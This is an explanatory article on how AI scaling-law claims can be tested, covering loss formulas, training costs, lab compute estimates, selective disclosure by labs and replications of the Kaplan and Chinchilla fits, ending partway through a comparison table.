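# Evidence about AI scaling: restricted access, unpublished failed runs and selective disclosure

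## What do scaling claims predict, and what would count as a test?

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text. Since about 2020 their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more text with more computing power. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of past training runs, that predict how much a model will improve as those quantities grow. Companies use them to plan expensive runs, and both optimists and skeptics cite them in arguments about how far AI will go. Outsiders have difficulty checking the evidence because only a few companies, called frontier labs, can pay for the largest runs, and they decide which results to publish.

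### How developers train and score a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but needs post-training to become a good assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's answers guide further training, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

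Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb, still in use, of about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

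Scaling laws mostly concern a base model's pretraining loss, which is its average surprise at each next token. Suppose a text begins "The train was" and continues with the four tokens "two", "hours", "late" and a full stop. The model uses the preceding text to assign a probability to each of these tokens, say 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.25. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the four surprises are 2.30, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. Their average, 1.15, is the loss on this text, and a lower loss is better. Loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The perplexity here is e to the power 1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Labs measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise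 score well by memorizing.

Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. If one company reports a loss of 1.9 on computer code and another reports 1.9 on web pages, that does not mean their models are equally good.

### The formula and how researchers fit it

The usual scaling law for loss is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss of a model that its developers trained well with that much compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "The train was" could continue with "two hours late" or "three hours late". The rest of the loss, A·C^(-a), is the part that more compute can reduce. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks. Ten times the compute multiplies this part by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, if a is 0.05, and by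 0.71 if a is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this part by the same proportion, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time.

Kaplan and colleagues found the pattern in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their formula was a power law with an exponent of 0.050 and no constant E. They knew that the loss could not keep falling this way, since natural language has some irreducible randomness, and they estimated where the trend would stop. In their fits, efficient training needed so little additional data as compute grew that the loss predicted from compute would eventually drop below what that amount of data allowed. The two trends crossed at roughly 10^24 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, although Kaplan and colleagues warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) added the constant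 and named the two parts irreducible and reducible loss.

The version that most developers now start from is due to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who split the reducible loss in two:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. The A here is a different constant from the A above. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between model size and data, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β), and the formula reduces to the simpler one in C alone.

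To fit the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They then used a search program to find the five constants that brought predicted losses closest to observed ones, with an error measure that limits the influence of outlier runs. The largest of the nine fixed budgets at which they compared model sizes was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They extrapolated the fit to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 200 times as much, which was the budget of an existing model named Gopher. The projection implied that Gopher was about four times too big for its budget and had been trained on far too little text. They trained the model that the formula recommended, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Their recommended split between model size and data differed sharply from that in another founding paper, by Kaplan and colleagues.

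### Two claims that are easy to run together

The weak scaling claim is that pretraining loss keeps falling predictably as compute and data grow. The strong claim is that more scale will also keep bringing large gains in general capability, without fundamentally new ideas. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, but its strong version is about new abilities that emerge unexpectedly. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, uses "strong" in a similar sense to the one here, but its "weak" hypothesis is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

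Gwern argues that lower loss should bring capability because a model learns easy regularities such as spelling and grammar first, so the remaining loss must come from the harder parts of text, which require facts and reasoning. Gains on those parts can look tiny when averaged over all the text. He estimates that a model that always picks the right pronoun for a named person gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she".

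An average also hides where an improvement came from. In the late train example, if a better model doubles the probability of "two" from 0.10 to 0.20, the average loss on the four tokens falls by 0.17. It falls by the same amount if the model instead doubles the probability of the full stop from 0.25 to 0.50. The first improvement may come from information about the railway, while the second comes from better prediction of where sentences end.

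So a run whose loss matches the forecast supports the weak claim but leaves the strong claim open. Kaplan and colleagues said it was still unknown whether lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. Later work found that it often does, but unevenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on some tasks start to rise only once loss has dropped below a threshold. Scores on other tasks get worse with scale, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas covers all the patterns. The most encouraging result is from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, who predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). Their forecasts missed by about two percentage points on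 average, and by more than five on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But the models they forecast used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and the benchmarks were well known, so the result is still some way from a forecast of general capability at the frontier.

The clause "with no fundamentally new ideas" also makes the claim hard to test, because people use AI models after post-training, and post-training methods change from year to year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore ask both what accuracy a given pretraining budget can reach with current methods and how stable the answer is as the field advances. A lab's new model may be much better than its last because of scale, a new training method, or both, and benchmark scores alone cannot separate these causes. An impressive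 product does not establish even the weak claim, because post-training may have made up for a disappointing base model.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak claim is falsifiable but uninteresting on its own. They find the strong claim interesting but unfalsifiable as usually stated, because people don't specify which abilities will appear or when. They are right about the vague versions, but this is less of a problem when someone names a benchmark, a score and an amount of compute beforehand.

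### What a real test requires

A real test of a scaling claim requires researchers to predict the result of a run well beyond the range of the fitted data, fix that prediction before the run starts, and report the result whether or not it matches.

Fixing the prediction in advance matters because a fit involves many choices, and a researcher who has seen the result can make them so that the curve passes through it. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted law changes with the range of compute and the set of runs included. The promise to report the result also matters, because a forecaster who publishes only successful predictions will have a perfect record even if the theory is wrong.

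OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 came close to this standard. OpenAI fitted the formula, including its constant, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the run began, it accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code without using any partial results. OpenAI also tried to predict a capability, which was how often the model would pass the tests in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions before training ended. These predictions did well, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI added that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

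This is good evidence that the weak claim held over four orders of magnitude. But OpenAI published the forecast only alongside the outcome, so it could have omitted a forecast that failed. The report also gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and withheld the model's size and the makeup of its training data.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has met the full standard at a smaller scale. It pre-registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, a run of 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* (2026) reports that the final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the run. The same page also shows a gap between loss and capability, since below about 10^21 FLOP, benchmark accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities models give to correct answers improve smoothly. A run of 10^23 FLOP is no longer large.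 A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026, some 13,000 times as much.

### Two curves that only a large run can separate

It may seem fussy to insist on runs far beyond the fitted range, when small ones are cheap and researchers can make hundreds of them. A worked example with invented but realistic numbers shows the reason. Suppose a team has trained models from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and that their losses scatter by about 0.02 around any smooth trend. Consider two formulas:

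- No floor: L = 3.00 × (C/10^19)^(-0.05)
- Floor of 1.0: L = 1.00 + 2.01 × (C/10^19)^(-0.083)

Dividing C by 10^19 only keeps the constants readable. The formula without a floor uses the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys scaling studies and reports that nearly all those that omit the floor get an exponent close to 0.05. At 10^26 FLOP, C/10^19 is 10^7, so the formula without a floor gives 3.00 × 10^(-0.35) = 1.340, and the formula with a floor gives 1.00 + 2.01 × 10^(-0.581) = 1.527.

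| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 3.010 |
| 10^20 | 2.674 | 2.660 |
| 10^21 | 2.383 | 2.372 |
| 10^22 | 2.124 | 2.133 |
| 10^23 | 1.893 | 1.936 |
| 10^24 | 1.687 | 1.773 |
| 10^26 | 1.340 | 1.527 |

From 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the curves cross twice and are never more than about 0.015 apart. That is less than the scatter, so the team cannot distinguish them with its data. At 10^23 the gap is 0.043, which is enough to raise suspicion, though a skeptic could blame a badly tuned run. At 10^26 the gap is 0.187, more than nine times the scatter.

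If the floor is real, a run of 10^26 FLOP ends with the loss that the no-floor curve predicted for about 7 × 10^24, so the lab has paid roughly fourteen times what that curve implied for that loss. Reaching the predicted loss of 1.340 would take about 200 times as much compute as the run used. Loss falls smoothly and predictably on both curves, but a lab that had planned on the no-floor curve would still see a plateau, meaning a lasting fall in the gains from scaling below what the earlier trend predicted.

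More careful small runs help only up to a point. If the team cut its scatter to 0.005, it could rule out a floor of 1.0, but a curve with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.062 would still fit about as well as one with no floor, and it would be nearly 0.08 higher at 10^26. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show that standard confidence intervals are too narrow once a forecast leaves the range of the fit, partly because they are calculated as if the formula had the right form, which is in doubt here. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fit can safely cross. Only 13 of those papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

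The two curves in the example start to diverge early, so a patient team could detect the difference at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. But loss could also follow the no-floor curve exactly up to 10^25 FLOP and bend only there, for instance because developers had run out of new text. No smaller run, however precise, would then show any sign of the bend.

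## Who can run the decisive experiments, and what can outsiders do instead?

Few organizations can pay for a training run large enough to reveal a bend in the scaling curve at 10^25 FLOP. Everyone else has to rely on small experiments, models that others have released, and guesses about how those models were made.

### What a large run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn FLOP into dollars:

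Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, which is 9.89 × 10^14 for the Nvidia chip they assume. Utilization is the share of that speed that a real run achieves, and they put it at 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. They assume a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At a utilization of 0.25, a chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $225 million. The cost is $120 million at the most favorable ends of their ranges and $560 million at the least favorable.

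The largest runs cost more than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 11 | $22 | One chip overnight |
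| 5 × 10^21 | 5,600 | $11,000 | Eight chips for a month |
| 10^23 | 112,000 | $225,000 | Marin's largest Delphi run |
| 10^26 | 112 million | $225 million | 100,000 chips for 47 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 560 million | $1.1 billion | Grok 4 |

These rough prices cover only the chips for one run that works the first time. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic make a run cheaper, but salaries, data and failed attempts add to the cost.

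University groups vary widely in their computing resources, but the second row reasonably represents a well-equipped one. A group with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to itself for a month can train a model with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than four orders of magnitude short of 10^26 FLOP and five short of Grok 4's training compute. A single run lasting a year on the same chips would still fall short of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of about 1,600.

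The leading companies measure their chips in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, in the equivalent number of H100s:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
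| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the large ones because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centers draw. If all its chips had worked on one job at 25 percent utilization, they would have reached 10^26 FLOP in under three days. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. These numbers are also a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

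The chips for an independent test exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So a government or a rich foundation could in principle rent enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it would also need a lot of preparation and engineers who can keep such a run stable.

### Most of a lab's compute goes to work that outsiders never see

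Preparation costs more than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6 percent of it to those final runs. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that a model has written), basic research, and models that the companies trained but never released.

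The Chinese figures for total spending come from stock-market filings. OpenAI's are less reliable, because Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents that investors saw in September 2024, and those documents included projections for the end of that year. All three percentages are shares of spending rather than of operations, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Still, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything else would have paid for about twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP at the price above. Even if inefficiency halved that, it would be far more compute than any outsider has.

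The labs spend this much because testing whether a new method still works at scale takes a lot of compute. A lab planning a large run has therefore already seen many intermediate results at sizes no university can reach, and it knows how often its forecasts at those sizes came true. Outsiders see a finished model and perhaps one successful forecast.

It also means that $225 million understates the price of an independent test. If a newcomer needed as much preparation relative to its final run as OpenAI did, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $2.3 billion in all. A newcomer could presumably save money by copying what is already known to work, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings at companies behind the frontier. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with such savings, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training compute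 is very uncertain.

### What a study at 10^19 FLOP can show

Small experiments can still answer questions that the labs leave open. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, asked how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected a publicly documented model recipe and a public training dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and training settings. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

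They then trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP each. Because the training data differed, they could not compare losses fairly, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. A formula that simply added their effects accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

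This is a clean experiment, and outsiders could do it because each run cost so little. With closed models, outsiders can't swap the data while keeping the recipe fixed. But the result doesn't carry over to 10^26 FLOP because, in Patel and Han's view, the main achievement of model research was to make large runs possible at all. As models grow, training can become unstable, or memory and bandwidth can run out, and many innovations exist to prevent this. These problems don't arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP, so experiments at that scale don't measure how much the innovations help to solve them.

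Other methods save compute mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who had only the small runs would report a 10 percent gain and probably stop pursuing the method.

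The value of data may change in the opposite direction. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. Large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality, since strict filtering leaves so little that developers have to repeat it dozens of times. The experiment was far too small to run into that problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which even the small 2019 collection can supply. At 10^26 FLOP, the same ratio calls for 18 trillion tokens, and a developer would have to repeat the 2019 collection 2,000 times.

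So the 12.0 and the 3.7 are good measurements of progress in public methods at small scale. The ratio between them could be quite different at the frontier, or even reversed. The study also didn't test the weak claim, since it measured how much compute the new methods save and did not check a forecast of a larger run's loss.

### Fitting trends to models that others have released

A researcher can collect the scores of existing models instead of training new ones, and plot those scores against the compute used to train each model. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 5,000 results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and evaluated a further 2,400 models themselves. The results cover six benchmarks and the years 2022 to 2026.

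Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, mostly because of post-training, so an average would be a poor measure of what a given amount of compute makes possible. The best score is also a poor measure, because it tends to rise with the number of attempts and can come from a model that was trained on the test. In one case, a model with a billion parameters scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 0.36.

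Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile, which is the score that only 2 percent of models with that much compute exceed. They assume that it follows an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^-(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set where and how steeply the curve rises. To fit it they use an error measure called pinball loss. A model that beats the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total error, while a model below the curve adds only 0.02 times its distance. The total is smallest when about 2 percent of the models lie above the curve. (They smooth the measure slightly to make the fitting easier.)

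The fitted curve gives scores of 0.83 on an instruction-following test, 0.56 on a broad knowledge test and 0.54 on hard mathematics problems at 10^24 FLOP. To test whether such scores hold over time, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Mathematics was the main exception. In a separate fit by model size, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose over the whole period from 0.03 to 0.94 on the mathematics problems and from 0.15 to 0.52 on the knowledge test. Better methods explain most of the gain in mathematics, while larger models kept a clear advantage on the knowledge test.

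This is useful evidence about capability after post-training, which small pretraining experiments can't provide. It is weaker evidence about scale. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they showed that the relationship lasted over time but did not test whether it extends to larger runs. The thousands of models also come from a small number of pretraining runs. Only 26 base models had ten or more descendants in any one period, and one, Llama 3 8B, accounts for 633 entries. The effective sample size for studying pretraining compute is therefore closer to a few dozen than to 5,000.

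It also contains only models that someone chose to release. Suppose developers train 1,000 models with a certain amount of compute and release the best 500. The curve is fitted to the score that the top 2 percent of released models exceed, which here means 10 models. A reader would think that one attempt in fifty does this well, when only one in a hundred does. If labs hold back their strongest models instead, the curve comes out too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They describe their curve as showing what a competent developer can reliably reach, but that seems too strong for a score that only 2 percent of the released models exceeded.

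The loss is greater for pretraining than for post-training. Omitting a weak fine-tuned model removes one point among hundreds, but when a lab abandons a pretraining run, the leaderboard also lacks every model that others would have built on it. The leaderboard can therefore show what successful runs led to, but not how often runs of a given size are disappointing.

### Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used

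Such plots also need a compute figure for every model. If a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, multiplying the two together and then by six gives a good estimate of the operations used in training. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. Zhang and colleagues therefore had far fewer models to work with when they studied closed frontier models, and they relied on public estimates of compute. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests showed no pattern. It is unclear whether compute had stopped mattering for mathematics or whether differences in post-training and errors in the estimates had hidden its effect.

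Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by counting chips. For GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 25 percent utilization, that is 8 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The range is much wider for some models, such as the video generator Sora Turbo, which Epoch AI estimates at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

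Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the price customers pay. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the forum post that puts a leading model of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. He assumed a profit margin and a level of hardware efficiency, and worked out that Anthropic could be running a model with about 650 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) at that price. He also assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, so the rule of six gives 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

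On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released information that outsiders can check such estimates against. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and second author on the 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues, said that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Several AI laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. McCandlish admitted that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

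Nesov revised his estimate the next day in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable from outside, but the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of four. In the previous section's worked example, a fourfold error in compute at 10^26 FLOP changes the expected loss by 0.07 to 0.10. The gap between the two rival curves there was 0.187, so one bad compute estimate could hide up to about half of it.

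The disclosure was not a complete surprise. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had written in 2025 that Anthropic told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog. At the prices above, $30 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A newer model can also use less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

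McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the exceptions to "most". Those exceptions could include the models that matter most here, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. So the statement does not refute Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model, though it makes such a high figure less likely for a typical one.

McCandlish did not explain the accounting in detail either. He reportedly confirmed that the figure includes post-training, but other items could change it considerably. It may or may not include the computing a larger model used to write part of the training text, or the earlier training of a base model that a lab keeps training and releases again under a new name, which Nesov believes both Anthropic and OpenAI do. Chips also perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers,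 so the same weeks on the same machines can produce quite different totals.

McCandlish explains the low figures by saying that recent gains came largely from better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports his view that a run's total compute is now a much weaker guide to a model's capability than its pretraining loss. He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. If he is right, a chart of Claude's progress is poor evidence about what larger runs bring, and can't refute the claim that they help, because the models improved while the runs stayed fairly small.

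### How much can outsiders test anyway?

One can object that testing the weak claim doesn't take a run of 10^26 FLOP, since researchers can check loss forecasts anywhere on the curve. Eight H100s can now perform 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest fixed compute budget in the Chinchilla study, in about eighteen days. Marin's successful forecast at 10^23 FLOP cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in chip time. If loss were erratic, or if the published fits were mostly luck, outsiders would have had many chances to notice.

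Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let outsiders run more experiments. If the developer has released the base model, an outsider can measure its loss on text written after training ended, without having to trust the developer's own number. Outsiders can compare models that split text into tokens differently by dividing each model's total loss on the text by the number of characters instead of tokens.

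McCandlish's disclosure also supports this argument. If many frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, their training compute was less than three orders of magnitude above that of Marin's largest run. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a larger gap of four orders of magnitude.

This is mostly right about the weak claim up to 10^23 FLOP, where the public evidence is strong and doesn't depend on any frontier lab's honesty. Open-weight models are less help above that, because each developer uses its own data and recipe, so their models don't lie on a single curve. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied how much such choices matter for benchmark scores in 92 open base models. Adding features of the architecture and the data, such as the share of computer code, improved predictions based on size and number of training tokens by 3 to 28 percent. They could include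 only models whose developers had published both size and token count, and they left out mixture-of-experts designs, which Patel and Han count among the important innovations for training at scale.

Successful forecasts at smaller scales also don't rule out a later shortage of text. A run of 10^23 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio needs about 580 billion tokens. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as that ratio recommends. At 10^26 FLOP, that would mean about 180 trillion tokens. They see no particular reason to think synthetic data won't fill the gap, but they did not test this, and at 10^19 FLOP they could not have run short of text.

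## How well does published scaling research hold up when others check it?

The best-known practical advice from early scaling research was wrong, and developers followed it for about two years. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. This implied that developers with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. Developers trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

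Hoffmann and colleagues overturned this advice in 2022, finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.50. For ten times the compute, they recommended making both about 3.2 times larger, whereas by their account the older advice was a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. They followed their own recommendation to train Chinchilla, which scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This was more than seven points above the much larger Gopher.

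A gap of 0.23 between two exponents produces a large difference when they are extrapolated far enough. If two teams agreed on the best model size at 10^19 FLOP and extrapolated with these two exponents, their answers at 10^26 FLOP would differ by a factor of about 41.

### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, and estimated the loss of a shorter run from the loss partway through a longer one. The learning rate had barely fallen by then, so the loss was higher than it needed to be.

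Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this theory by repeating the original mistake and then removing its possible causes one at a time. They used 16 sizes of model, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and analyzed more than 900 runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

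| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Also counting the output layer's operations | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every possible token, understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and by up to about 90 percent for the smallest. In the 2020 setup, warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. Each update also used half a million tokens, so small models received only a few hundred updates.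 Hoffmann and colleagues gave the right advice but were mostly wrong about why the earlier paper had missed it, since the schedule they blamed accounted for only about 0.03 of the difference.

All these faults hurt small models the most. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup and tuned the batch size and learning rate, the loss fell a lot in small runs and only slightly in large ones. Badly tuned small runs therefore make the loss curve look steeper than it is, which exaggerates the benefit of scale. The quality of the fit did not reveal the error, because the line with the wrong exponent of 0.835 explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, compared with 99.7 percent for the line with the corrected exponent.

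Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar result by a different method. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as those in the 2020 study. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the model can process, and they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

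Pearce and Song call this the primary cause, but in the table above a change in counting explains less than half of the gap. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two teams started from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73, partly to correct for the large batches. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88 and Pearce and Song from 0.73, so Porian and colleagues had a larger gap to explain. Both teams found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little and that the exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues was about right.

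The explanation was also cheap to find. The largest compute budget that Porian and colleagues analyzed was about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs around $60 at the prices in the previous section. A university group could probably have found the fault in 2020 if one had looked for it.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which corrected Kaplan and colleagues, also contained a mistake. It estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. Two compared runs directly and gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size. The third fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and gave 0.46, which Hoffmann and colleagues considered close enough.

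Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a chart in the original paper, where each dot was a model, its position showed size and compute, and its color showed loss. They extracted the positions and colors from the PDF's graphics code and matched each color to the chart's scale. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs this way, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five models trained on very little text for their size and fitted the formula to the rest.

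| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (loss that remains with unlimited scale) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

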